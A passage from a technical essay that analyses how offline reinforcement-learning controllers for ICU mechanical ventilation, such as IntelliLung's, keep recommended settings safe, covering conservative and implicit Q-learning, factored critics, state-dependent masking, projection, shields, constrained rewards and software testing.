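where $a_{\text{data}}$ is what the clinician did. The first term is a smooth stand-in for the highest Q-value, so the penalty lowers high estimates in general and raises the estimates of recorded actions. To see how strongly it affects each action, convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 100%, with higher values getting larger shares. The penalty lowers an action's estimate if its share exceeds the frequency with which clinicians chose it, and raises the estimate if its share is smaller.

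| Action | Estimated value | Share | Clinicians' frequency | Effect of the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 31% | 60% | Raises the estimate |
| B | 0.5 | 31% | 40% | Raises the estimate slightly |
| C | 0.7 | 38% | 0% | Lowers the estimate |

The estimate for C will fall, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many actions and states, so data on similar actions can push the estimate back up. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves only that, with a sufficiently strong penalty, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is not too high. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high, particularly if clinicians used that action often. Yu and colleagues make the penalty stronger when the program is uncertain about the patient's state, but the penalty still does not exclude actions outright.

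**Implicit Q-learning** avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the maximum over all actions with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. HybridIQL, the IntelliLung controller that uses this method, weights values above the expectile four times as heavily as those below it. If clinicians chose equally often between two actions worth 0.4 and 0.8, the ordinary average would be 0.6 and the expectile would be 0.72.

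The program then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than the expectile. In HybridIQL, an action 0.05 points better gets the maximum weight of 100, and one 0.05 points worse gets 0.007. For comparison, an hour with the heart rate outside its safe range subtracts 0.083 points. HybridIQL therefore mostly copies the recorded choices that it estimates to be better than expected, even if only slightly.

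Imitation keeps the policy near the data, but the policy can still choose settings that clinicians never used. HybridIQL fits a bell curve to each setting, which gives some probability to every value. The policy can also mix settings from two different treatment styles, as the earlier example of PEEP and driving pressure showed.

**Ensemble** methods train several Q-networks on the same data and use the lowest estimate of each action's value. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this reduces the overestimation that unfamiliar actions cause. If five networks' estimates for a familiar action range from 0.49 to 0.52, taking the minimum hardly changes its value, but an unfamiliar action with estimates from 0.2 to 0.9 is valued at 0.2.

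The method fails if all the networks are wrong in the same way. If five estimates fall between 0.85 and 0.90, their minimum is at least 0.85, even if the true value is 0.1. Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), the method behind HybridEDAC, adds a training term that makes the networks differ more. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports that EDAC needs up to 90% fewer networks than a plain ensemble. In HybridEDAC, the term applies only to the numerical settings, not to the choice between volume and pressure control. Yousuf and colleagues also had to keep the term small to prevent unstable training.

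None of these methods can detect a harmful habit among clinicians, because they exclude only choices that clinicians rarely or never made. The program can learn to avoid such a habit only from the rewards.

### Higher estimated returns, less familiar choices

Yousuf and colleagues compared their three controllers by estimated return, or total reward, and by the coverage score, which is higher when choices are closer to recorded practice. They estimated the return with fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts a policy's results from old records. FactoredCQL, the discrete controller, combines conservative Q-learning with the list of 1,870 combinations.

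| | Clinicians | HybridIQL | FactoredCQL | HybridEDAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated return | −8.83 | −6.90 | −5.42 | −3.02 |
| Coverage, all settings | – | −0.38 | −28.53 | −38.13 |
| Coverage, tidal volume | – | −11.77 | −70.74 | −167.77 |
| Coverage, PEEP | – | 3.00 | −29.89 | −8.76 |
| Coverage, driving pressure | – | 3.74 | −18.04 | −4.99 |
| Coverage, respiratory rate | – | 4.37 | 0.75 | 2.49 |
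| Coverage, oxygen fraction | – | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.74 |

All three controllers have a higher estimated return than the clinicians, and those with higher returns have lower coverage. HybridEDAC may have found better treatment by departing from usual practice, or that departure may have inflated its estimated return. The evaluation method also learns from the records, so its estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar choices, and the authors acknowledge that it can overestimate values when a policy differs greatly from the data. The table therefore doesn't show whether patients would benefit.

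The team thinks HybridIQL is the method clinicians are most likely to accept, because it has a higher estimated return than they do while staying close to their practice. HybridIQL is a reasonable choice for a first trial.

Most of HybridEDAC's low score comes from tidal volume, even though its overall distribution of tidal volumes looked similar to the clinicians'. Earlier studies relied on comparing such distributions, but if clinicians give 6 ml/kg to patients with stiff lungs and 9 ml/kg to the others, a policy that does the reverse could have an identical distribution.

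The coverage score measures how unusual a tidal volume is for a patient, not whether it is too large or too small, so the gap between −11.77 and −167.77 doesn't show which policy is safer. If HybridEDAC gave smaller breaths to patients whom clinicians had overventilated, its score would fall even though its treatment had improved.

The list of combinations does little to keep a policy close to practice. FactoredCQL can choose only combinations that clinicians used, but its coverage score is −28.53. Part of the low score may come from converting bins into numbers, since the best conversion alone lowered HybridIQL's score to −35.99. The list can't prevent the rest, because it allows a combination even for a patient who would never have received it.

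### Limiting each change

Roggeveen and colleagues call their one-step limit on changes "king-knight". On a grid of PEEP and oxygen categories, the policy can move one step in any direction, like a king in chess, so it has at most nine options, including no change. The rule also limits the settings from which the policy can recommend stopping mechanical ventilation. If the patient isn't on a ventilator, the policy can choose any action.

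This rule prevents sudden changes, which the paper describes as risky for unstable patients. It is a hard limit on how fast a setting can change, but it does not limit the level the setting can reach. PEEP has four categories, so an hourly policy can go from the lowest to the highest in three hours without breaking the rule.

How much protection this gives depends on who changes the settings. In an advisory system, each recommendation starts from the settings the physician chose. If the physician rejects a rise in PEEP, the next recommendation can be at most one step above the old level. In a closed loop, the controller starts from its own last choice, so small errors in the same direction can add up. The study tested the rule on past records, where every recommendation started from a physician's choice, so it couldn't reveal such drift.

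The results also don't show how much the restriction helped. The researchers trained 69,120 models on records of 1,118 intensive care admissions for Covid-19 and evaluated each one with and without the restriction. In the first round, 17,182 of the 138,240 resulting policies performed well, but the article doesn't report restricted and unrestricted policies separately.

Their best policies often chose higher PEEP or higher oxygen than physicians did, but usually not both. Their network had a separate value for each combination of settings, so it could learn this kind of pattern for an individual patient, which IntelliLung's discrete controller can't do.

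### Adding up one value per setting

The sum that IntelliLung's discrete controller uses to score a combination is called a factored critic:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d(s, a_d)$$

Here $a_d$ is the bin chosen for setting $d$, and $D$ is the number of settings (six for IntelliLung). Each $q_d$ depends on the patient's full state but on only one setting. The method comes from *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023).

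The advantage is that each value is based on far more data, because the network learns 37 values per state instead of 1,870. A particular combination with a PEEP of 12–16 may be rare, but every hour at that PEEP helps to estimate the value of that PEEP setting, whatever the other settings were.

Tang and colleagues tested the factored method, which assumes that treatment effects add up, on a simulator of sepsis with three treatments, each either on or off. With fewer than 5,000 simulated patients, it consistently did better than learning a separate value for each of the eight combinations. With more data, the ordinary method eventually overtook it, because extra data reduces random error but not the error from assuming that effects add up. The factored method also did better when the data never included the best treatment for a patient's state, a treatment that a strict rule against unfamiliar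 actions would have blocked.

They also used real records of 19,287 patients with sepsis, in which the treatments were intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The ordinary method almost never recommended more than 500 ml of fluid, while the factored method did so more often, as clinicians do for the sickest patients.

The sum is exact if three conditions hold. Each setting must affect its own aspect of the patient's condition, the reward must be a sum of separate parts, one for each setting, and the policy must choose each setting based only on that setting's aspect. Tang and colleagues show that the sum can also be exact when these conditions fail, but checking this requires knowing exactly how patients respond. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions from causal statistics, assuming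 that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. IntelliLung's data may violate that assumption, because the state variables don't include extracorporeal lung support.

Ventilator settings interact, which makes it difficult to value a combination by summing a separate value for each setting. Respiratory rate and tidal volume multiply to give minute ventilation, so the benefit of a faster rate depends on the size of each breath. PEEP and driving pressure add up to the plateau pressure, but raising that pressure by 4 cmH2O matters much more at 30 than at 15. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) considers such a sum a reasonable approximation when settings interact weakly, and notes that full independence is probably rare in practice.

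Some interactions are harmless, such as when two treatments help separately and help even more together. Adding their separate effects then gets the size of the benefit wrong but still leads to the right combination. Tang and colleagues warn against the method when the interaction works against the separate effects, as with two drugs that each raise blood pressure but lower it when combined.

The earlier example of PEEP and driving pressure was of this kind, since raising either one helps but raising both is dangerous. That example assumed that clinicians had never raised both, so the list of recorded combinations would block the choice. The table gives the sums that best fit the true values if clinicians had sometimes raised both, first when 1% of the recorded hours have both settings raised and the other three options have 33% each, then when all four options are equally common.

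| | True value | Estimate, both raised in 1% of hours | Estimate, all equally common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither raised | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| Only PEEP raised | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Only driving pressure raised | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Both raised | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.3 |

In the first case, the controller chooses the dangerous combination. It turned out badly in the records, but they contain too few such hours to outweigh the good results of raising each setting alone. The combination is also on the list, because clinicians used it. With equal amounts of data, the controller makes the opposite error and raises neither setting, although raising either one alone would be better.

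Conservative Q-learning only partly corrects this. Its penalty also works through the separate values, so it can match how often clinicians raised each setting but not how often they raised both together. In the first case, clinicians raised PEEP in 34% of hours, driving pressure in 34%, and both in only 1%. The penalty treats the two choices as independent, which implies that clinicians raised both in about 12% of hours.

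Landers and colleagues tested how badly the sum can fail. In their navigation task, a program chooses several movements at once, and some combinations lead into a pit. With 65,536 possible actions and no pits, their method scored −8.2 and the factored method −24.4, where higher is better. When half of the interior positions were pits, the scores were −54.8 and −902.6. Even with only five pits in a grid of 25 positions, their method scored −7.5 and the factored method −531.5. The factored method failed even though it included batch-constrained Q-learning, which prefers familiar actions.

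The task, a grid with pits, was designed to have strong interactions, whereas most changes in ventilator settings have gradual effects. Clinicians' records also contain far fewer disasters than the task's data, in which most of the moves were random. But the result for five pits is relevant to ventilation because, as in that grid, most combinations are harmless and a few are very dangerous.

Tang and colleagues suggest adding terms for known interactions or going back to a separate value for each combination. For IntelliLung, the first option would add 63 values for the pairs of respiratory rate and tidal volume bins, and 42 for the pairs of PEEP and driving pressure bins. The network would then learn 142 values per state, still far fewer than 1,870, and could represent that a PEEP and a driving pressure are each acceptable alone but dangerous together. It would still need enough records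 of dangerous pairs to learn that they are dangerous, and clinicians try to avoid using those pairs.

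## Limits that depend on the patient's condition

PEEP and driving pressure add up to the plateau pressure, so a designer can write this relation into the software as a rule instead of relying on a network to learn it from records. The program then checks every proposed setting against the rule, using the patient's own measurements.

### Writing the rules

The table lists rules for the combinations that separate ranges miss. The numbers are examples, and clinicians would have to choose the real ones.

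| Limit | Mode | Rule | What the program must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau pressure | Pressure control | PEEP + driving pressure ≤ 30 cmH2O | The settings |
| Plateau pressure | Volume control | PEEP + tidal volume / compliance ≤ 30 cmH2O | Compliance |
| Driving pressure | Volume control | tidal volume / compliance ≤ 15 cmH2O | Compliance |
| Breath size | Pressure control | compliance × driving pressure ≤ 8 ml/kg | Compliance, height and sex |
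| Minimum ventilation | Both | rate × (tidal volume − 150 ml) ≥ 3 litres per minute | In pressure control, compliance |
| Change per step | Both | new setting − old setting within a fixed amount | The current settings |

For the 70 kg man in the earlier examples, the driving pressure rule allows breaths of up to 750 ml at a compliance of 50 ml/cmH2O. With a separate ceiling of 8 ml/kg, the limit is 560 ml, so the pressure rule has no effect. At a compliance of 20 ml/cmH2O, the pressure rule allows only 300 ml, or 4.3 ml/kg. Together, the two rules therefore allow larger breaths when his lungs are healthy than when they are stiff, which a fixed range cannot do.

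The minimum volume of air per minute excludes the 150 ml of each breath that only fills the airways. Otherwise, 35 breaths a minute of 170 ml each would count as about 6 litres, although only 0.7 litres would get past the airways.

Staff measure compliance by briefly holding the lungs inflated with the flow stopped, but they often don't record the result. IntelliLung's state variables include the airway pressure during inflation and the observed tidal volume, so a program could combine these with the current PEEP to make a rough estimate of compliance every hour. Yu and colleagues use a similar shortcut in pressure control, taking peak pressure minus PEEP as the driving pressure. In volume control, the peak also includes the pressure that pushes gas through the airways. The shortcut therefore underestimates compliance, but this error favours smaller breaths.

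A limit on how much a setting can change per step should depend on the direction of the change. Suppose the man is getting 8 ml/kg when his compliance falls from 50 to 20, so that his driving pressure jumps from 11 to 28 cmH2O. If the controller may change tidal volume by only 1 ml/kg an hour, it needs four hours to bring his driving pressure below 15. The limit should therefore apply to increases in tidal volume but not to decreases, as long as ventilation stays at or above the minimum. For oxygen, increases should be quick and decreases gradual. In a closed loop, a second limit on the total change from the last settings a physician confirmed would stop many small steps from adding up.

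### Masking by state

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways of enforcing such rules by what happens to an unsafe action. The software can keep the controller from choosing it (masking), change it to the nearest permitted action (projection) or swap it for a different one (replacement). All three rely on a function that checks whether an action is safe given the patient's current state. This function must reject every unsafe action, even if it also rejects some safe ones.

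Masking suits a controller that picks from a list. IntelliLung's discrete controller has at most a few thousand usable combinations, and a computer can check all of them in well under a second. At a compliance of 50, seven of its nine tidal volume bins keep the 70 kg man's driving pressure at or below 15 cmH2O. At a compliance of 20, only the bin from 3 to 4 ml/kg does. The check has to use the top of each bin, because part of the bin from 4 to 5 ml/kg exceeds the pressure limit at that lower compliance.

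A mask that depends on the patient's condition must apply during training, just as a fixed mask must. But the program has to use the mask for the next state, because if a patient's lungs are about to stiffen, fewer settings will be allowed an hour later.

Masking is harder for a controller that outputs numbers. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the action space to a box with the same centre. If PEEP ranges from 0 to 20 and driving pressure from 0 to 26, the centre is at 10 and 13, where the plateau pressure is already 23. The largest such box that stays under a plateau pressure of 30 has an area of 49, while the full acceptable region has an area of 392. The controller would lose seven eighths of its acceptable choices, so projection is usually more practical for numerical outputs.

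### Projection, and what counts as near

Projection solves a small optimisation problem for each proposal $a$:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}} \ \text{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to all the rules}$$

Suppose a controller in pressure control proposes a PEEP of 14 cmH2O and a driving pressure of 20 cmH2O. Their sum is 34, which exceeds the plateau limit of 30 by 4. If only the plateau limit applies, the nearest permitted settings by Euclidean distance are a PEEP of 12 and a driving pressure of 18, which splits the reduction equally. If clinicians want to keep PEEP at 14, driving pressure falls to 16.

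The following table assumes a compliance of 20 ml/cmH2O and 24 breaths a minute.

| Distance measure | PEEP | Driving pressure | Breath (ml) | Ventilation beyond the airways (litres per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original proposal | 14 | 20 | 400 | 6.0 |
| Plain distance | 12 | 18 | 360 | 5.0 |
| Settings scaled by the width of their ranges | 12.5 | 17.5 | 350 | 4.8 |
| PEEP held | 14 | 16 | 320 | 4.1 |
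| Driving pressure held | 10 | 20 | 400 | 6.0 |

All four corrections satisfy the rule, but they are different treatments. Holding PEEP makes sense if the lung collapses easily, but it reduces the patient's useful ventilation by a third. Holding driving pressure suits someone with severe acidosis or low blood pressure. Choosing the distance measure is therefore a clinical decision, although a programmer may make it without noticing. The software produces the third row if it projects the network's scaled outputs before converting them to cmH2O, which applies weights that nobody would have chosen on medical grounds.

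The rules also interact. If PEEP is held and ventilation beyond the airways must be at least 5 litres, the projection has to raise the rate from 24 to 30 to make up for the smaller breaths. A program that applies the rules one at a time could miss this, or meet one limit by breaking another.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that some discrete choices have no meaningful distance between them. Ventilation mode is an example, since volume control is neither near to nor far from pressure control. The simplest solution is to project within the mode that the controller proposed.

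When the optimisation succeeds, the corrected settings satisfy every rule as the software calculates it. In pressure control, this caps the pressure that the ventilator applies, and the calculation does not require the patient's compliance. In volume control, the cap is only as accurate as the compliance estimate. Projection also leaves no margin for error, because it puts every corrected proposal exactly on the boundary.

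### Shields and barrier functions

A shield replaces an unsafe action with a permitted one, which need not be the closest. Krasowski and colleagues describe an early design in which the controller ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked one that passes. This avoids the distance problem and would work well for a controller that already has a Q-value for every combination of settings. Other shields switch to a simple backup controller or pick a permitted action at random, though random choice may be fine for a simulated drone but not for a patient.

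When a shield rejects the controller's proposed settings, the obvious backup is to keep the ventilator's current ones. The shield must check these too, because settings that were safe an hour ago may not be safe now. The shield guarantees that any settings it sends have passed the check, as long as at least one backup always passes.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Penalising the controller whenever the safety check intervened improved training further. I would give the ranking little weight for ventilation, where the controller learns from records and the equations are far less certain.

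 The survey behind the comparison found 47 studies, on drones, cars, power grids, robots and similar systems, and none on treating patients.

These checks look at the settings and the patient at one moment. Some quantities respond slowly. After a cut in ventilation, blood carbon dioxide climbs over many minutes, so a check on its present value can pass while the patient is heading for the limit. A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how fast the patient may approach it. Let $h$ be the remaining distance to the limit. In steps of an hour, the condition is

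$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\kappa)\,h_t$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. Take a carbon dioxide pressure of 50 mmHg (about 40 is normal), a limit of 60 and a $\kappa$ of 0.5. The distance is 10, so the controller may choose only settings that are predicted to leave at least 5, which means a rise to 55 at most. In the next hour it could allow 57.5, and so on, without ever reaching 60.

The guarantee requires a model that predicts carbon dioxide and a known bound on what the model leaves out. If fever or a change in the lungs could add up to 3 mmHg an hour, the predicted rise must stay within 2. A mucus plug that adds 15 exceeds the bound, so the guarantee no longer holds. The fast version of the method also assumes that the settings enter the equations linearly, but ventilation depends on rate multiplied by tidal volume.

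A predictive filter looks further ahead, accepting an action only if it can find later actions that keep the patient within limits and end in a state where a known controller could keep him within them indefinitely. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that met these conditions. Hovering is a final state of this kind for a drone, but there may be no state in which fixed treatment keeps a patient with worsening pneumonia safe.

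The formal guarantee also assumes that the system starts in a safe state. A patient who arrives with a blood pH of 7.05 is outside the safe limits, so the guarantee doesn't apply until treatment has brought him back within them.

### What a wrong compliance does

Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover everything the real system might do, given what the designers don't know about it. For most of the rules above, the main unknown is the patient's respiratory compliance.

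Suppose the program estimates the man's compliance at 25 ml/cmH2O when the true value is 20. In volume control with a PEEP of 15 cmH2O, the rules allow a tidal volume of 375 ml, which gives a predicted driving pressure of 15 cmH2O and a plateau pressure of 30. The actual pressures are 18.75 and 33.75 cmH2O, so both exceed their limits even though the software predicted that neither would.

In pressure control, underestimating compliance is the harmful error. If the program assumes a compliance of 40 ml/cmH2O and the true value is 50, it allows a driving pressure of 14 cmH2O to stay within 8 ml/kg, but the patient gets 700 ml, which is 10 ml/kg.

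Breathing effort can cause larger errors. If the ventilator applies a driving pressure of 14, the patient's own muscles add the equivalent of 6, and his true compliance is 20, he takes in 400 ml. A program that ignores the effort divides 400 by 14 and gets a compliance of 28.6. If it then switches to volume control at 400 ml, it predicts a driving pressure of 14. Once sedation stops his effort, the ventilator has to supply all of the pressure, so the driving pressure rises to 20.

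A designer can add a margin for compliance estimates that are 25% too high by having the program keep the predicted driving pressure at or below 12 instead of 15. At an estimated compliance of 25, this cuts the largest breath from 375 to 300 ml. If the estimate was right, the patient unnecessarily loses a third of the ventilation that gets past his airways.

It is better to measure the plateau pressure soon after each change and correct the estimate. At 24 breaths a minute, a controller that waits for its next hourly step would deliver 1,440 breaths before it could react. Even an accurate compliance value is only an average over an uneven lung, as Merola et al. stress.

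### Limits on an average

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limit into the learning problem. The designer defines a cost $c$ alongside the reward, and the program looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected cost stays below a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

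The $\mathbb{E}$ in the constraint is an average over patients and hours. Suppose the cost is 1 for every hour with a plateau pressure above 30, and the budget is 1% of hours. Among 1,000 patients ventilated for 100 hours each, the policy may then allow a total of 1,000 hours above the limit. It would satisfy the constraint if every patient were above the limit for one hour, but also if ten patients were above it for their entire stay.

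In offline learning, the program also has to estimate the average from old records, which is unreliable for actions that rarely or never appear in them. Krasowski and colleagues class these methods as soft constraints without formal guarantees. But the methods don't need a model of the patient, so they can discourage harms for which nobody can write a reliable rule, such as kidney injury days later.

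Hao and colleagues also describe ventilation as a constrained problem, but their system enforces the constraints through debate and vetoes among language models. They write that it enforces mechanical safety "unconditionally". In severe simulated cases, tidal volume still broke its limit at a rate of 1.19%, compared with 18.85% for a simpler prompting method. Tidal volume is a setting in the mode they used, so one line of code clipping it at the same limit would have brought the rate to zero. For clinical use, they call for hardware limits, such as pressure valves, that override the program.

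### Rewards for staying in range

IntelliLung has no constraint on the patient's condition, only the safe-range reward described earlier. With $p_i$ for the seven measurements and $w_i$ for their weights, Yousuf and colleagues calculate it as

$$r_{range} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}_{[a_i,b_i]}(p_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the measurement is between $a_i$ and $b_i$, and 0 otherwise. The safe ranges include a pH of 7.3 to 7.45, a carbon dioxide pressure of 28 to 55 mmHg and an oxygen saturation of 88% to 96%.

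This reward sets no firm limit, because the program can give up part of it for gains elsewhere. The problem is made worse because the penalty is the same however far a measurement is outside its range. A pH of 7.29 is penalized as much as a pH of 6.9, and an oxygen saturation of 97% as much as one of 70%. Larger deviations may still lower the total reward through their later effects on survival and time on the ventilator.

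The reward influences what the controller learns. Average Q-values had a correlation of 0.37 with the range reward, compared with 0.04 when the team combined the same ranges with a large reward for survival. This is useful evidence about reward design, but a correlation across episodes gives little information about any one patient's worst hour.

Yu and colleagues reward a fall in driving pressure from one step to the next. Over a stay, these changes add up to the first value minus the last. Apart from the effect of discounting, the controller therefore earns the same reward for lowering a patient's driving pressure from 25 to 12 cmH2O on the first day as for leaving it at 25 for a week and lowering it to 12 at the end. Penalizing the level of driving pressure at every step would distinguish the two cases.

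Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, subtract a fixed amount from the reward when tidal volume reaches 10 ml/kg and another when inspired oxygen reaches 60%. They chose penalties over prohibitions because patients in severe respiratory failure may need these settings. This reasoning is convincing for oxygen. For tidal volume, a penalty at 10 ml/kg and a somewhat higher hard limit would keep the flexibility while still setting a maximum.

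### Filters from guidelines and from uncertainty

*Guideline informed reinforcement learning* tests hard rules and rewards side by side. Using American intensive care records, den Hengst applied the guideline filter to a finished policy in one version and while the program was learning its Q-values in the other. Both versions chose guideline-compliant actions more often than the unfiltered controller, with little loss of estimated reward. The higher compliance is nearly automatic, since the filter removes the other actions. The small loss of reward matters more, because it suggests that compliance didn't require giving up much expected survival.

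The guideline's targets for the patient's condition were used only in the reward, and they had no positive effect. This is a reason not to rely on such rewards for safety, though it doesn't prove they are useless. The survival estimates are also unreliable, because they depend mostly on the few recorded patients whose treatment was similar to what the learned policies would choose.

*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* lists this work and a filter based on uncertainty among the safety-focused approaches to ventilation.

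That 2026 paper describes the filter as a source of uncertainty-aware recommendations. The filter comes from *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024). Eghbali and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely clinicians are to choose each of 343 combinations of tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen. They then used 2,927 patients who were not in the training data to find a probability threshold. The controller picks the combination with the highest Q-value among those above the threshold.

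The method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that, at the level that performed best, the permitted set contains the clinician's own choice at least 85% of the time, however the data are distributed. The guarantee covers only what clinicians choose, so it doesn't bound the patient's pressure, oxygen or risk of death.

The 85% is also an average, so it could combine 93% for the typical four fifths of patients with 53% for the unusual fifth. The 85% holds only if new patients resemble those used for calibration, who all came from one Boston hospital. Eghbali and colleagues suggest that future work adapt the threshold to the patient's state.

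The weakest part of this design is its handling of cases where no action passes the filter. This happens when the network can't predict what a clinician would do and spreads its probabilities over so many combinations that none reaches the threshold. The controller then drops the filter and takes the action with the highest Q-value among all 343, so patients lose the protection when the network's predictions are least certain. Keeping the current settings and calling a physician would be safer.

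### When no setting meets every limit

Rules about pressure and gas exchange can also leave nothing to choose from. Suppose the 70 kg man must have a driving pressure of at most 15 cmH2O, a rate of at most 35 and a carbon dioxide pressure of at most 60 mmHg. Assume that he produces 200 ml of carbon dioxide a minute, and that a fifth of each breath is wasted in air sacs with little blood flow, in addition to the 150 ml in the airways. The standard equation for carbon dioxide in the blood is

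$$PaCO_2 = \frac{0.863 \times 200}{\text{useful ventilation in litres per minute}}$$

| | Compliance 20 | Compliance 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest breath at a driving pressure of 15 | 300 ml | 270 ml |
| Useful part of each breath | 90 ml | 66 ml |
| Useful ventilation at 35 breaths a minute | 3.15 litres | 2.31 litres |
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 55 mmHg | 75 mmHg |

This patient can just meet all three limits at a compliance of 20, but at 18 no setting meets them all. A safety margin can also make the limits impossible to meet together. If the estimate is 20 but the program allows for a true value of 16, the largest breath is 240 ml, and he needs 290 ml to stay below 60 mmHg, so the limits conflict only because the estimate is uncertain.

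When no setting satisfies every limit, projection has no solution, and the software must not pick a setting arbitrarily. Some solvers return the last point they tried, which may violate any of the limits. The designer has to decide beforehand which limits can be relaxed, in what order and by how much.

A fixed order of priority is simple but crude. Hao and colleagues put pressure limits ahead of pH when the lungs are stiff. In one simulated patient, their system kept driving pressure at 12–14 cmH2O and didn't reach the oxygen target until the ninth hour. Removing the component that promotes lung protection raised the oxygen score in severe cases by 5% and lowered the lung mechanics score by 58%. Removing the one that promotes oxygenation lowered the oxygen score by 21% and raised the lung mechanics score by 31%. Better arbitration can find good compromises, but it can't remove the conflict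 between oxygenation and lung protection.

Priorities that change with severity are closer to how physicians decide. A rule might put the driving pressure limit first while pH stays above 7.2, then let driving pressure rise just enough to restore pH, up to a second limit of 18 cmH2O. With normal bicarbonate, this patient's carbon dioxide pressure of 75 mmHg means a pH of about 7.13. Raising driving pressure by one cmH2O, to about 16, would bring carbon dioxide back to 60 mmHg and pH to 7.22, and most clinicians would probably accept that increase. If 18 cmH2O weren't enough, the program should stop choosing settings and hand control to a clinician.

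Yu and colleagues could measure how common such conflicts are by trying all 13,440 combinations on each of their digital twins. That would show which patients had a solution that the controller missed.

To be useful, a handover must show the physician the conflict, such as a choice between a driving pressure of 16 and a carbon dioxide pressure of 75. If the system reports only that it found no valid action, the physician has to work out the conflict at the bedside. The physician may also have options that the controller lacks, such as turning the patient face down, treating a blocked airway or starting external lung support.

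## Testing a bounded controller before clinical use

A controller may run for weeks before it is used on a patient for whom no setting satisfies every limit, so the code that calls a physician in that case has to work the first time. Developers can test that code and the limits without involving a patient. Finding out whether the settings within the limits help patients is much harder. Developers can score a controller on old records or run it on simulated patients, but when Yu and colleagues did both, the two methods ranked controllers very differently.

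### Software checks

Testing starts with the corners of the permitted ranges, where every setting is at its lower or upper limit, because there are few of them. The IntelliLung controllers choose four settings in each of two modes, which makes 16 corners per mode and 32 in all. In the simple formulas for plateau pressure, breath size and minute ventilation, the result never falls when a setting rises, so the highest and lowest results are always at corners. Calculating all 32 for the stiffest and the most compliant lungs the unit treats therefore gives the worst values the ranges allow.

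Rules on combinations of settings can be tested against known correct answers. Of the 567 whole-number pairs of PEEP and driving pressure in IntelliLung's ranges, a filter with a plateau limit of 30 cmH2O should block exactly 136, as calculated earlier. If it blocks 153, it is also blocking plateau pressures of exactly 30 cmH2O, and if it blocks none, it is not switched on.

Some errors appear only for certain patients, such as the earlier one from rounding tidal volume to the nearest 10 ml after the range check. A test patient with a predicted weight of exactly 70 kg doesn't reveal this error, because the ceiling of 12 ml/kg is 840 ml and rounding doesn't change it. But when the test covers men and women of every height from 140 to 200 cm, in 1 cm steps, the rounded volume exceeds the ceiling in 60 of 122 cases. The excess is at most 5 ml, which is harmless, but it would make the claim that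 no output leaves its range false.

A missing input can make a controller's output invalid even after clipping. Programs often represent a missing number by a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. One missing blood pressure can therefore turn every output of a neural network into NaN. In Python, `min(max(x, 3), 12)` and `min(12, max(3, x))` both limit an ordinary number to between 3 and 12, but if `x` is NaN, the first returns NaN and the second returns 3.

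A controller that picks settings from a list can fail less visibly. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, treats NaN as the highest value when it searches for a maximum. If all the network's outputs are NaN, the search returns the first item on the list. If the list runs from low to high, the patient gets the lowest rate, the smallest breath, the least PEEP and the least oxygen. Every setting is in range, so the controller will pass a test that checks only ranges. The test should require the software to reject the result, keep the current settings and raise an alarm.

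Tests also need to cover extreme inputs, because someone will eventually enter a height in metres instead of centimetres. For a man, a height of 1.74 gives a predicted weight of −87 kg, and 6 ml/kg then comes to −523 ml. The range check in ml/kg passes this too, because the setting is still 6 ml/kg.

Outdated values are harder to spot than missing ones. Peine and colleagues filled gaps in VentAI's training records by carrying the last value forward, but only up to a time limit, because a value held too long is probably wrong. Bedside software needs a similar limit. To test it, a tester can freeze the blood oxygen reading at 95% while every other measurement gets worse, and record how long an alarm takes to sound.

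Reward functions need tests as well. DeepVent, a controller from 2022, learned partly from changes in a score of how sick the patient was. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula in which the reward is positive when this score rises, which means the patient is getting worse. That is probably a misprint, but running the code on one patient known to have improved would show whether it has the same error.

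Testing is easier if the final range check is separate from the network, because the check is then a few lines of code that testers can run on millions of inputs in seconds.

The ventilator also adds error. *PVP1—The People's Ventilator Project*, a 2022 paper on an open-source ventilator, describes automated software tests and a run of at least 70,000 breaths without a failure. Even so, peak pressure was 9% off its target when airway resistance was very high. For a target of 35 cmH2O, that is an error of about 3 cmH2O, so a limit that holds in software may not hold exactly in the airway.

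### Scoring a policy on old records

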